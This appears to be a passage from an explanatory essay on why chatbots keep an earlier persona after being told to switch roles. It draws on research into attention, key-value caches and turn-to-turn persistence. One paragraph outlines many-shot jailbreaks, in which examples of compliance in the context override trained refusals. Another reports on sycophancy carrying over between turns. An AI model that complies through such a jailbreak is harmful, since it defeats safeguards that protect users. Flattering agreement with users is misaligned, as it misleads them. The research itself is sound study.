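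In practice, the notary would probably start out more likely than the pirate, since he resembles the default assistant. That would raise the log odds of a switch from pirate to notary and lower those of the reverse switch by the same amount. The equation therefore predicts that switching from notary to pirate is harder, if the instruction and the old replies have the same weight in both directions.

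The calculation also assumes that each reply comes from either the notary or the pirate, but a real reply can mix the two. A model chooses one token at a time, and on the Bayesian account each choice averages over the roles that are still plausible. If the notary's probability is 0.73, the pirate still has some influence on every token, which could produce a reply such as "Aye, a written agreement is prudent".

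But the number of old replies can't be the whole explanation. In the personality experiment by Jia and colleagues, every switch came after a single round of dialogue, so *N* was always 1, yet the new instruction lost much of its effect for some traits and none for others. The equation could fit those results only with a different prior or weight for each trait, and with one data point per switch, such constants could fit almost any result.

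### The first reply after the switch

After the chatbot answers line 10, its answer joins the history and also counts as evidence. The derivation of the belief equation allows for mixed evidence by subtracting the number of examples of one kind from the number of the other, then applying the discount for the total number. The experiment didn't test this, because all the examples in a given context fitted the same persona.

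In the invented case with four pirate replies, the notary starts with a probability of 0.73. If the first answer after the switch is a fifth pirate reply, the notary's probability falls to 0.68. If the answer is in the notary's voice, the evidence against him shrinks to (4 − 1) / √5, or about 1.3, and his probability rises to 0.84. The first answer matters more when the roles are evenly matched. After nine pirate replies, the notary's probability is 0.50. Another pirate reply lowers it to 0.46, while a notary reply raises it to 0.62, so that one answer determines which role is more likely.

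Chatbots usually pick each word partly at random, so two users who send identical messages could end up with different characters. One user might get an "Aye" that makes the next "Aye" more likely.

Text can start to count as evidence for a role within a single reply. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) had Llama-3.1-70B answer a question about looking at the stars while playing a pirate captain, a drill sergeant or a noir detective. G. then ran each answer through the same model under a prompt that described the model only as a helpful assistant, and measured surprise, or how improbable the model's predictions made each token. Over the first 20 tokens, average surprise was two to three times as high under the assistant prompt as under the role prompt. By the 80th token, the gap had narrowed considerably.

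This resembles a chat in which the operator has replaced the pirate's system prompt but kept her replies. After a few dozen words in her voice, the model predicts more words in that voice despite the new prompt. G. interprets the change as belief moving from the assistant to the role, but calls the Bayesian explanation speculative. Some of the drop in surprise could also come from the subject matter, since any text about stars gets easier to predict as it goes on. Because the words all belonged to one reply, the experiment doesn't show how much influence they would have after a new instruction.

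### When a model treats its own words as evidence

The model produced its own "Aye" without learning anything new about what the user wants, so it is a mistake to treat that reply as evidence for the old role. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues called this kind of mistake self-delusion in *Shaking the foundations* (2021) and illustrated it with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog.

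Suppose an expert knows which of two boxes contains a prize and always opens that box. A model learns to predict the expert by watching many rounds, in which the expert's choice reveals where the prize is. The model then has to choose a box itself, with no information about where the prize is, and picks box 1 at random. If it treats its own choice as if the expert had made it, it will assign probability 1 to the prize being in box 1, when the correct probability is still one half.

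To fix this, the researchers treat the model's own actions differently from its observations, because "one cannot learn from one's own actions, but only from their effects." They model the choice of box 1 as an intervention, so it doesn't change the probability that the prize is in any given box. If the choice has a visible result, such as a frog jumping out, the model should learn from that result.

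In the loan conversation, the user's wishes correspond to the location of the prize. People who write dialogue know which character is speaking, so an "Aye" in a model's training text is good evidence that the speaker is a pirate. But when the chatbot writes "Aye" by chance after line 10, the word isn't evidence of which role the user wants. If the chatbot treats it as evidence anyway, a small lapse can lead to a longer one.

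The chatbot should still take some earlier replies into account. In line 3, the pirate calls her ship the *Gannet*, although her description mentions no ship. If the user later asks about her ship, she should still call it the *Gannet*, because her reply made that true within the story. Ortega and colleagues allow for this, saying that it is correct to treat an action as evidence of a hidden fact when the action comes first and determines that fact. The chatbot's replies can therefore settle details of Captain Barrow's life, but the user decides whether the chatbot keeps playing her.

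A clear instruction should also prevent the mistake, which arises only while the model's predictions leave some doubt about the role. In the box problem, a model that already knows where the prize is learns nothing from its own choice, even if it treats that choice as evidence. Likewise, if line 10 fully settled who was speaking, a stray "Aye" would not affect the next reply.

Chat models respond differently to text they have written themselves. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, compared how widely models spread their predictions over possible next tokens. Models trained as assistants made much more concentrated predictions when continuing their own text than when continuing another model's, even when every model in the comparison was playing a pirate. The original Llama model, before assistant training, showed no such difference.

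That finding complicates experiments that use replies the model didn't write. Identical histories have the same effect whoever wrote them, but a researcher may not word a pirate's replies the way the model would. Bigelow's team wrote the persona's answers into the chat, so their curves might underestimate or overestimate the influence of replies a model wrote itself. G. and Lindsey measured how confidently a model continues its own text, but not whether a role is harder to leave when the model wrote the earlier replies.

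### Does a new instruction mark a boundary?

The belief equation assumes that one persona lies behind the whole context, and Bigelow's team never told a model to switch characters. But developers train chatbots to follow instructions, using conversations in which the style or character normally changes on request. A model trained this way should assign a high probability to a change of voice after line 10, however consistent the voice was before it.

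The Bayesian account can accommodate this with a different pair of hypotheses. The speaker could be a pirate who will stay one, or an actor who plays whichever character the latest instruction names. Line 1 told the chatbot to begin as a pirate, so both hypotheses predict the pirate talk in lines 3, 5, 7 and 9 equally well. Those lines therefore aren't evidence for either hypothesis, and neither would a hundred more like them be.

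*The Persona Selection Model*, by Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic, contains a related argument about training. Models trained to write insecure code can become malicious in other ways, as though the code were evidence of their character. This doesn't happen if the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code. Marks and colleagues explain that code written on request is evidence of following instructions rather than bad intent. By the same reasoning, a pirate's voice adopted on request is weak evidence of who will speak once the request changes. The comparison is loose, since a conversation doesn't alter a model's weights.

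The same essay also supports the opposite side, because under the persona selection model, earlier conversation helps determine which version of the assistant appears. The authors use this to explain many-shot jailbreaks, in which a user fills the context with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests and the real assistant then complies too. The long run of examples overcomes behaviour that the developer trained into the model.

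If the actor hypothesis is right, the first reply after line 10 matters even more than in the earlier calculation, because it is the first one on which the two hypotheses disagree. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the actor has a probability of 0.95 and the permanent pirate 0.05. An actor would lapse into the pirate's voice in 5% of first replies after the switch, while a permanent pirate would use it in 95%. The odds in favour of the actor start at 19 to 1. After a single lapse they are

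19 × (0.05 / 0.95) = 1,

or 50%. A second lapse would bring the actor's probability down to 5%. On this view a user should correct the first "Aye" at once, because two replies that ignore an instruction do more damage than any number that came before it. Some evidence suggests that contradictory examples can indeed have this effect. According to *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026), Camassa and Shiller found that models can stop following an instruction and start following a pattern after repeated examples that contradict the instruction.

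Neural networks can learn to set aside old evidence when they are given the point where it stops being relevant. *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* (2026) trained transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, on sequences of numbers whose underlying rule changed partway through. Networks that received the exact position of the change learned the ideal strategy. Other versions kept relying on the old rule and made errors almost ten times the baseline level. One that received only the range of possible positions averaged over all of them, which is a sensible response to uncertainty but leaves the old rule with some influence. Because these networks were trained specifically on sequences that change, the results show that a network can learn to discount evidence from before a change, but not that every chatbot has learned to.

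"You are now Edmund Hale" marks exactly where the new role starts, and chat models often favour the most recent instruction. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) describes tests in which two instructions conflicted, each embedded in realistic text such as an operator's prompt or a page of saved notes. Models followed the later one more than half the time in 25 of the 26 combinations of model and reasoning mode. This supports the idea that models treat a new instruction as a replacement, but the tests included only a single earlier instruction, without a series of replies that had followed it.

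Models can also reverse a judgement within one text. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) asked a model to rate a story's emotions after each sentence. In one story, the happiness rating fell when the hero dropped into a hole and recovered when he rescued the creatures trapped below. The researchers note that earlier work, including the persona experiment, mostly used lists of examples that all supported the same conclusion. In ordinary text, some sentences provide much more evidence than others, so the number of sentences or replies may be a poor measure of evidence. However, readers expect a story's mood to change, and a model may treat a speaker's identity as less changeable.

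Even a model that recognises a boundary may not act on it. Sinha and colleagues joined unrelated chats to test whether models would drop the earlier one. They also scored how well the models detected the join, with 1 meaning that a model found every join and raised no false alarms. For Llama 3.1 8B in chats between personas, a cue phrase such as "switching gears" raised the score from 0.55 to 0.77. But the cue hardly helped the model leave the old messages behind, and it still listed them as relevant at nearly every join. Llama 3.1 8B is also the main model in the belief experiment, so at least for that model, a switch may not work as a clean boundary.

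The two versions of the account lead to different predictions about long conversations. If old replies accumulate as evidence against the notary, the first reply after line 10 should show more of the pirate after sixteen pirate replies than after four. If the instruction works as a boundary, the number of pirate replies should make no difference. The two role-switching experiments in the previous section can't be used to tell which version is right, because neither measured carry-over after histories of different lengths.

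Making the conversation longer would not be a fair test either, because Sinha and colleagues found that most models became worse at detecting a change of subject the later it came. A late switch might therefore fail because the model misses the boundary. Instead, a researcher could fix the history at sixteen replies and vary how many are the pirate's, with plain answers making up the rest. If four pirate replies caused as much carry-over as sixteen, the boundary version would be the better explanation.

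## What inside the network carries the old role forward?

In a transformer, only attention moves information from one position in the text to a later one. The rest of the network processes each token separately. So if the answer to line 10 begins with "Aye", the pirate role influenced it through attention to earlier text, whichever version of the Bayesian account is right. In open models, researchers can measure this attention and alter what it retrieves without changing the text of the conversation so far.

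### How earlier text reaches a new word

The model represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers that a stack of layers updates. Each layer contains several attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) describe three smaller vectors that each head computes for every token. The key indexes the kind of information at that token, the value holds the information itself, and the query determines which earlier keys count as a good match. The key-value cache stores the keys and values.

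Suppose the model has processed line 10 and is about to write the first word of its answer. Each head compares the query at the current position with the stored keys, then mixes the stored values according to how well their keys match:

*sⱼ* = *q* · *kⱼ* / √*d*

*wⱼ* = exp(*sⱼ*) / Σᵢ exp(*sᵢ*)

output = Σⱼ *wⱼvⱼ*

Here *q* is the current query, *kⱼ* and *vⱼ* are the key and value of token *j*, and *d* is the number of entries in a key. The score *sⱼ* measures how well *q* matches *kⱼ*, and the weight *wⱼ* is the share of attention that token *j* receives.

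Suppose a head has only three tokens to attend to. "Arr" in line 3 scores 2, "notary" in line 10 scores 1, and "loan" scores 0. These scores give weights of 67%, 24% and 9%, so the head's output consists mostly of the value stored for "Arr". If "notary" scored 3 instead, its weight would rise to 71% and that of "Arr" would fall to 26%. Because the weights always add up to 100% and none is ever exactly zero, a new instruction can reduce the pirate's share of attention but can't eliminate it.

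The model adds each head's output to the vector at the current position, and later layers build on the result. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for every possible next token. If it picks "Aye", it computes a key and a value for that token, which attention heads can use at later positions.

A real model does this on a much larger scale. Beckmann and Butlin calculate that when Llama 3 70B processes its 101st token, it draws on 64,000 links, each carrying 128 numbers, to the previous 100 tokens. These links can carry much more than the identity of a word. In one experiment they describe, Claude wrote a second line to rhyme with "grab it". The model's activations already represented "rabbit" before it began that line, and attention carried the plan forward until it wrote the word. The values stored for "Bah!" in line 7 could likewise include information about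 the speaker and her dislike of paperwork.

The keys and values cached for a word also depend on the text before it. In *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran Llama-3.1-8B twice on the same sequence of words, once with a system prompt describing Nurse Reyes, a terse emergency-room veteran, and once with a prompt describing Priya, an anxious graduate of a coding course. When they replaced the keys and values from the nurse run with those from the Priya run, the model's internal state moved toward Priya.

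If the operator switches to the notary by replacing line 1 with Edmund Hale's description, the model has to process the pirate's lines again, and their new keys and values will reflect that description. If the switch comes in line 10 instead, the old keys and values stay in place. Replacing line 1 might therefore weaken the pirate role a little more than you'd expect from the text alone, but the experiment didn't include a switch partway through a conversation.

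### Is the role stored in one place?

If the model condensed its role into a single vector just before answering, a developer could replace that vector without editing the conversation. In *As X, Do Y*, Xu (2026) tested this idea on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, with prompts such as "As a software engineer, review this design". Xu measured the change the persona made to the vector at the last token of the prompt, then subtracted that change in one layer. Xu counted an answer as in character if its first 80 tokens contained at least one term typical of the persona, such as "scalability" for the engineer or "symptoms" for a doctor.

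With the prompt intact, 16 of 24 answers contained such a term, and after the subtraction, 15 did. When Xu deleted the persona from the prompt, only one did. The model can retrieve the persona text again for every word it writes, so it evidently doesn't depend on a single summary of its role.

Xu also tried the reverse, inserting vectors for the combined effect of persona and task into a prompt with no persona text. The model's predictions moved only slightly toward those it made with the full prompt, and inserting the vectors in up to nine layers did no better. These were single-turn prompts with no earlier replies. In the loan conversation, the description and four replies all contain the pirate persona, so a change at one position would probably do even less.

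### Editing the stored replies

Beckmann and Butlin tested whether past replies in particular carry a persona forward. They used a conversation from the study of the Assistant Axis, a direction in a model's activations that separates its default assistant from other characters. In that conversation, a user gradually leads Qwen 3 32B to describe itself as conscious. Beckmann and Butlin call the resulting persona Aura, a name they take from the philosopher David Chalmers.

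Researchers ran the whole conversation through the model and then edited its cache. In layers 32 to 47, they shifted the stored activations toward the assistant by about 15%, but only at the tokens of the model's own past replies. They left the text and the stored activations for the user's messages unchanged.

They then asked "who are you?" ten times. Each time, the unedited model called itself a "ghost in the machine" and the edited model called itself a "language model." They also asked 12 questions on subjects such as inner experience and AI safety, and collected ten answers to each. A judge model scored the answers on a scale from 0 (the assistant) to 9 (Aura), and the edit lowered the average from 5.5 to 2.1.

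This is the most direct evidence that the model's own replies preserve a persona through their stored activations. A later message can't change those activations. Clearing the cache wouldn't change them much either, because the model would recompute nearly the same ones from the transcript.

In a companion experiment, Beckmann and Butlin kept the model's activations near the assistant while it wrote its replies, but did not adjust them while it processed the user's messages. During those messages, the activations were almost the same as in the normal conversation, where Aura had taken over the replies. Along this axis, the model seems not to maintain its persona while it processes the user's words. It appears to recover the persona when it starts writing again, partly from its past replies. In the loan conversation, the pirate persona might be largely inactive during line 10 and return as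 the answer begins.

Beckmann and Butlin call both results preliminary. The results come from one model and one conversation, in which Aura emerged gradually, without an instruction to adopt or drop a role. The edit also pushed the stored replies toward the assistant, so it may have worked by strengthening the assistant as well as by weakening Aura. In a switch from pirate to notary, the same edit might produce the default assistant instead of the notary. A closer test would wait until after line 10, shift the stored pirate replies along a direction that separates the pirate from the notary, and check whether the "Aye" disappears.

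Some of the Aura persona also remained after the score fell to 2.1. The user's messages still encouraged it, and the words of the old replies still described it. Because the edit was small, the remaining score can't show how much each contributed.

Sun and colleagues' main experiment suggests that the middle layers matter most. They asked Nurse Reyes why a sourdough starter had died, and as the model answered, they replaced its cache with one from a run in which Priya had answered the same question. They counted words and phrases typical of Priya, such as "um" and "bootcamp". Replacing the cache in layers 9 to 20 of the model's 32 produced 15.5 of these per 100 words, in fairly varied language. Replacing it in layers 1 to 8 produced essentially none. Replacing it in later layers or in the whole network also transferred Priya's manner, but the answers became repetitive, with phrases such as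 "three months, three months, three months".

Replacing the early layers' stored values failed even though the values closely matched Priya's afterward, so a researcher who finds pirate-like activations in the cache can't assume that the next reply will sound like a pirate. It is also unclear how much of the effect came from Priya's persona and how much from her words, because the transplanted cache included the answer she had been writing. The experiment covered one pair of characters, with ten samples of at most 50 tokens for each setting.

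### Copying from the same position

Attention to past replies can also preserve their form. Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, studied agents, models that carry out a task over many rounds of actions and results. Their attention plots showed diagonal lines across the earlier replies. The tenth token of a new reply, for example, attended unusually strongly to tokens around the tenth position in each previous reply. The researchers call this pattern, and the imitation that seems to go with it, conversational inertia.

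The researchers measured the diagonal pattern by averaging the attention heads in the final layer and adding up the attention to tokens within five places of the matching position. As the conversation grew, attention to the model's own replies rose steadily, attention to the user's messages stayed about the same, and attention to the system prompt fell. The researchers connect the pattern with induction heads, which match the current text to an earlier passage and make the model more likely to repeat what followed it.

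If chatbots do the same when they play characters, the old role may be especially likely to influence the start of a reply. The pirate opens her replies with words such as "Arr", "Aye" and "Bah", so the first word after line 10 lines up with several examples of her voice. Later words would line up less well. The diagonal was probably stronger for the agents than it would be in ordinary conversation, because their replies all had the same format, a thought followed by an action.

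A bad example can keep affecting an agent even after the example is deleted from its context. In a maze experiment, researchers started an agent from the same square each time but gave it one of two invented histories. One moved sensibly toward the goal (left, left, up, up), and the other went back and forth (right, left, right, left). The agent then had 60 steps to finish. It did much worse after the back-and-forth history, even when software kept only the latest six rounds and so soon deleted the invented moves. By then, the agent had copied the pattern into its own moves, which kept the pattern in the context.

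With that six-round limit, the agent scored 3.1 after the bad history. It scored 32.8 with clipping, which let the history grow to 12 rounds and then deleted all but the latest round. A stray "Aye" after line 10 could persist in the same way as the bad moves, since each new lapse would replace older examples as they dropped out of the context.

Wan and colleagues also tried to train the model to imitate its earlier actions less. At each step of a task, they had it choose one action with the full history in its context and another with only the recent rounds. They assumed the second action would be less imitative. When the two differed, they trained the model to prefer the second, using an adapter that adjusted 0.4% of its parameters. This method, Context Preference Learning, doesn't require knowing which action worked. The training set contained 1,000 pairs from each of eight tasks, including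 mazes, online shopping, household chores and word games.

The table gives average scores out of 100 across the eight tasks. The "summaries" column gives scores for a clipped history plus a model-written summary of the deleted rounds.

| Model | Full history | Latest six rounds | Summaries | Clipped history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.4 | 64.9 | 68.8 | 68.9 |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 59.0 | 67.4 | 70.8 | 72.5 |
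| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.3 | 58.6 | 57.9 | 59.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B after training | 47.9 | 58.7 | 58.3 | 59.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.6 | 66.0 | 67.5 | 71.1 |

The full history gave the lowest average in every row, although it contained the most information. Clipping gave the highest average, but it beat the six-round limit by less than a point for the untrained Llama. Summaries added little to clipping, which suggests most of their benefit came from deleting the old rounds.

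The preference training helped Qwen by two to five points but barely helped Llama. Before training, Qwen repeated its previous action 28% of the time in a crafting game, compared with 6% for Llama. The training reduced Qwen's diagonal attention by more than 10%, a larger drop than in its overall attention to past replies. Qwen's scores on two tests of general knowledge and reasoning barely changed.

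These results fit the idea that diagonal attention causes imitation, but Wan and colleagues say they haven't established that it does. Clipping removes old mistakes and irrelevant details as well as examples to copy, so it could raise scores for several reasons. The training also changed many things in the network at once. A direct test would block only diagonal attention and check whether the model stopped repeating itself.

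None of the tasks involved playing a character. An agent that repeats a failed move does worse on its task, but a chatbot that imitates its earlier replies may be staying in character, which the user wants until line 10. Training a model to ignore its past replies could therefore help it switch roles when asked, but also make it worse at staying in a role the user still wants.

Clipping has a similar drawback. On some household tasks, the agent failed when clipping removed its record of which places it had already checked. In a role-play, the chatbot might forget the name of the pirate's ship.

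### Do behaviours persist from turn to turn?

In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) connected internal activations to behaviour over whole conversations. They studied three behaviours: refusal of a request, hallucination (here, giving a wrong answer) and sycophancy (going along with the user's doubtful judgement). They generated 100 conversations for each combination of three open models and six sets of questions.

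The researchers treated each conversation as a Markov chain with two states, one with the behaviour and one without it. In a Markov chain, the probability of the next state depends on the current one. For refusal, the chain is defined by two probabilities, the chance of another refusal after a refusal and the chance of another compliant answer after a compliant one. These lie on the diagonal of the table of probabilities, so their sum is called the trace.

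If earlier answers made no difference, the trace would be 1. For example, a model that refuses 70% of requests whatever it did before would repeat a refusal 70% of the time and repeat compliance 30% of the time, and 0.7 + 0.3 = 1. On the SORRY-Bench requests, these figures were 0.90 and 0.67, for a trace of 1.57. The models refused 90% of the time after a refusal but only 33% of the time after complying. The difference, 57 percentage points, is the trace minus 1.

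The average trace was 1.31, so a behaviour was 31 percentage points more likely after a turn that had shown it than after one that had not. However, the researchers had grouped similar questions together. A chatbot might refuse two neighbouring requests for dangerous information even in separate chats, which would raise the trace without any influence from the earlier answer.

Two further tests help with this problem. In one, the researchers shuffled the questions so that consecutive questions were unrelated. In the other, which used only Llama 3.1 8B, they compared the model's answers to the same question after different previous states. The last column below is the sum of the two probabilities they report for that test.

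| Behaviour and test | Similar questions | Unrelated questions | Same question, Llama only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, SORRY-Bench | 1.57 | 1.09 | 1.17 |
| Refusal, Do-Not-Answer | 1.59 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| Sycophancy, user gives right answer | 1.33 | 1.12 | 1.20 |
| Sycophancy, user gives wrong answer | 1.14 | 1.06 | 1.13 |
| Hallucination, TriviaQA | 1.12 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Hallucination, Natural Questions | 1.13 | 1.00 | 1.03 |

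With unrelated questions, the average fell to 1.06. Simhi and colleagues conclude that a change of topic largely removes the influence of history. But shuffling also removes the similarity between neighbouring questions, so some of the original effect may not have come from history. With the question held fixed, the average is about 1.10, which is smaller than 1.31 but still above 1. This suggests that earlier answers have some effect. The 1.10 and 1.31 aren't strictly comparable, because the 1.31 covers three models and a larger pool of questions.

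The researchers then recorded the activation vector at the first token of each answer, about 85% of the way through the network. They averaged the vectors for each state and measured the angle between the two averages. The averages for refusing and complying were 34 to 67 degrees apart, depending on the model and the questions. The angles were 15 to 28 degrees for sycophancy and 6 to 14 degrees for hallucination.

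Behaviours with larger angles also had higher traces, with a rank correlation of 0.78. When a model changed state between turns, its activations rotated by an average of only 77% of the full angle, as if part of the previous state remained. Simhi and colleagues call this a geometric trap, in which a wide gap between two states makes it harder for the model to switch between them.

Some of their own results count against that explanation. On SORRY-Bench, the rotation was 94% complete, even though refusal was among the most persistent behaviours. If incomplete rotation caused persistence, refusal should have rotated less than the others. With unrelated questions, the angles stayed about the same while the traces fell close to 1, so a wide gap alone can't keep a model in its old role. The researchers acknowledge that they found only a correlation.

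The method would work for roles. A judge could mark whether each reply after line 10 contains any sign of the pirate, and the trace of the chain would show whether one pirate-like reply makes another more likely. The published numbers don't transfer to roles, because nobody told the models to stop refusing or start agreeing. An explicit instruction might break the pattern, and a character has many habits, which could disappear at different rates.

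Two of the findings suggest what to look for in a role switch, and the first is the effect of topic. People often change a chatbot's role to hear another view on the same subject, as the user does in line 10 by repeating the question about the loan. If related topics strengthen the influence of the conversation history, this kind of switch is harder, and the notary's answer to a question on another subject might show less of the old role.

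The other finding is that the latest turn mattered most. Answers two and three turns back had a much smaller but still positive effect. If roles behave the same way, sixteen pirate replies should cause only slightly more carry-over than four, and one good reply from the notary should help considerably. In a simple Markov chain, the influence of a state is multiplied by the trace minus 1 each turn. With a trace of 1.31, a gap of 31 points after one turn would fall to about 10 after two and 3 after three.

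Simhi and colleagues also found the effect in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since replaced. They ran every test except refusal, and the average trace was about 1.11 for GPT-5 and 1.13 for Claude Opus 4.5, compared with 1.18 for the small open models on the same tests. They couldn't measure the angles because the companies don't release these models' activations.

### Fading attention to the system prompt

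An older explanation, which Li and colleagues call attention decay, is that the model attends less to the system prompt as a conversation goes on. In their 2024 study of drift, they measured the share of LLaMA2-7B's attention that went to the system prompt. In the attention head they plotted, the share stayed roughly level while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply at the next turn.

If a head spread its attention evenly over all the text, the system prompt's share would shrink smoothly with every new token, whoever wrote it, rather than in steps. Li and colleagues offer a geometric explanation for the steps, which they prove for a simplified network. The vectors for the model's own words stay within a narrow region around the text they continue, while a user's words can introduce new directions. If so, the pirate's replies would stay close to her description and could help preserve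 her voice as attention to the description declines.

The same study found that a chatbot can pick up another speaker's instructions. In the tests, two chatbots talked to each other under different system prompts, such as "Always reply in French" for one and an instruction to be joyful for the other. As the chatbot under test drifted from its own instruction, it gradually began to follow its partner's, which it could infer only from the partner's messages. A chatbot can therefore pick up a role from the user's messages as well as from its own earlier replies.

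To counter the decay, Li and colleagues devised split-softmax, which increases the system prompt's share of attention while the model runs. If that share is π, the method replaces it with πᵏ, where *k* is between 0 and 1, and scales down the attention to everything else so that the total is still 1. For example, if the system prompt receives 4% of the attention and *k* is 0.5, its new share is

0.04⁰·⁵ = 0.20,

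or 20%. The share for the rest of the conversation falls from 96% to 80%. A smaller *k* makes the change stronger, and a *k* of 1 leaves attention as it was.

Li and colleagues tested split-softmax on LLaMA2-70B-chat in 16-turn conversations. Every method they tried for strengthening the system prompt also lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test, so they compared the methods at similar drops in that score. Split-softmax kept the chatbot to its instructions as well as or better than repeating the system prompt did, without taking up space in the context. It worked better than repetition early in the conversation but worse later. The researchers proposed attention decay as a hypothesis about the cause of drift. The success of split-softmax supports this only indirectly, because extra attention to an instruction could help a model follow it even if drift had another cause.

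Attention decay doesn't explain why a chatbot would resist a new instruction, though it is a plausible explanation for drift, in which the only description of the role gets farther back as the conversation grows. When the model answers line 10, the notary's description is the most recent text in the context, and the pirate's description is the one that would have faded. If fading were the only cause, a long conversation would make the pirate easier to replace.

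An explanation of carry-over must therefore include the replies in between. In the agent experiments, the model's attention to its own replies grew as its attention to the system prompt fell. By line 10, the pirate's description may matter little, while her four replies supply keys and values that match the task of writing a fifth. However, attention share doesn't directly measure influence, because the effect also depends on which values the heads retrieve.

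Fading could still contribute if the operator switches roles by replacing line 1. The notary's description would then be at the start of the context, separated from the new answer by all the pirate's replies. Split-softmax should help in that case because it would strengthen the notary's description. If line 1 still described the pirate and the switch came in line 10, split-softmax would strengthen the pirate's description instead.

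## Why do example-based and retrieval-based personas switch poorly?

An example-based prompt defines a chatbot's character with a description and sample lines. A retrieval-based prompt adds passages that software picks from a database because they resemble the user's latest message.

Retrieval had the lowest Transfer score in the Neeko experiment, but the experiment couldn't isolate the cause. Three explanations are plausible: the old replies compete with the new role's examples, retrieved passages supply facts but little tone, and the search can return material about the old character. Nobody seems to have tested these explanations in a role switch, so the evidence comes from related experiments.

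### How the prompts are built

The simplest persona prompt does little more than name the character. Yu and colleagues told their models to act like a given character, use that character's tone and vocabulary, and "know all of the knowledge" the character has. *ChatHaruhi* (Li, Leng and colleagues, 2023) describes two weaknesses of a nearly identical prompt: the model has to rely on whatever it learned about the character in training, and its replies still sound like the underlying chatbot.

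They therefore built a system that adds scenes from the novel, film or TV series in which the character appears. It covered 32 characters, starting with the anime heroine Haruhi Suzumiya. Its formula for a reply is

*a* = argmax *P*(*a*′ | *s*ᵣ, *D*(*q*, *R*), *H*, *q*, Θ)

In words, *a* is the most probable reply given everything to the right of the bar. *R* is the character, and Θ stands for the model's weights. The other four symbols make up the context, in this order:

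| Symbol | Contents | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| *s*ᵣ | System prompt: an instruction to play *R*, with notes on personality and verbal habits | None given |
| *D*(*q*, *R*) | Scenes featuring *R* that resemble the current question | 1,500 tokens with GPT-3.5 |
| *H* | Earlier questions and replies | 1,200 tokens, or about 6 to 10 rounds |
| *q* | The user's current question | None given |

To choose the scenes, the software converts the question and every stored scene into vectors called embeddings, which place texts with similar meanings close together. It then picks the scenes whose vectors are closest to the question's. Because the scenes come from stories, they also contain narration and other characters' lines.

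Li and colleagues noticed that chat models tended to avoid repeating text from their context, so they used the system prompt to instruct the model to reuse the character's original lines where they fit. Avoiding repetition could reduce carry-over, at least of whole phrases. They judged the system only by comparing sample replies and did not describe a switch between characters.

When the persona changes, the software could replace *s*ᵣ and *D* with the new character's material, but *H* would still contain the old character's replies. The new role could have more text than the old one, since its scenes can take up 1,500 tokens and the history only 1,200. But the history comes after the scenes, so the old replies are closer to the question.

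### The loan conversation under each method

Suppose the application switches from Captain Barrow to Edmund Hale by replacing line 1 of the loan conversation with material about Hale. Lines 2 to 10 stay as they were. The new material, again invented, could include any of these lines:

| Line | Type | Text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Description | You are Edmund Hale, a notary: formal, exact and careful about documents. |
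| 1a | Sample line | Kindly read each page before you sign it. |
| 1b | Sample line | A signature, a date and a witness, if you please. |
| 1c | Sample line | I should not care to rely on anyone's memory. |
| 1d | Retrieved passage | A private loan agreement should be in writing and state the sum and the repayment dates. |
| 1e | Retrieved passage | Hale once drew up a loan agreement between two brothers. |

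The next table shows how many lines support each role when the model answers line 10. The pirate's five lines are her four replies and the message in which the user calls her "Captain". The notary's lines include line 10.

| Material about Hale | Notary lines | In his voice | Pirate lines | In her voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 2 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Description and sample lines | 5 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
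| Description and retrieved facts | 4 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Description, sample lines and retrieved facts | 7 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

Sample lines make the two roles about even. Retrieved facts also add to the notary's total, but without sample lines, the only examples of speech are the pirate's. If the application kept a description and three sample lines for the pirate and added the notary's example-based prompt after them, the notary would have nine lines and the pirate five.

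This count can't predict which role the model will play, because it gives a short sample line the same weight as a direct instruction.

### Old replies as competing examples

The position and format of an example can matter as much as its content. In *RoleLLM*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2023) used BM25, a search method based on shared words, to find five exchanges from a character's script that resembled the user's question. They formatted these as earlier turns of the chat, as though the user had asked each question and the model had answered in character.

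GPT-4 ranked answers from this chat layout and two alternatives on questions about Chinese characters. Answers from the chat layout came first 63.3% of the time, answers from an ordinary prompt containing the examples came first 29.8%, and answers produced without examples came first 9.3%.

The pirate's replies are actual earlier turns, which is the layout that worked best. If the notary's sample lines are in the system prompt, they may therefore have less influence than the same number of pirate replies. This is an inference from single questions, since Wang and colleagues did not test longer conversations. A developer could give both the same layout by writing the notary's samples as earlier turns too.

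In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (March 2026) gave models four to eight examples, one of which followed a different rule from the rest. In the arithmetic task, a question mark stood for plus, minus or times. For instance, 8 ? 6 = 14, 3 ? 5 = 8 and 9 ? 4 = 13 all indicate addition, but 7 ? 2 = 5 indicates subtraction. For 6 ? 3, the majority rule gives 9, while the odd example's rule gives 3. The other task used invented words for colours and objects, and one example gave the wrong colour.

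The researchers tested four small models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Without examples, the models got 32% to 42% of the arithmetic questions and 3% to 8% of the vocabulary questions right. With four correct examples, their accuracy was between 82% and 99%, so they depended on the examples.

A single conflicting example lowered accuracy by an average of 16 percentage points, and by as much as 58 points in arithmetic. Accuracy fell even when the other seven examples were correct, and the size of the drop depended on the conflicting example's position. When the conflicting example turned a correct arithmetic answer into a wrong one, Qwen3-4B followed that example's rule 81% of the time and Llama-3.2-3B 71%. Choosing at random between the two wrong operators would have matched the rule about half the time.

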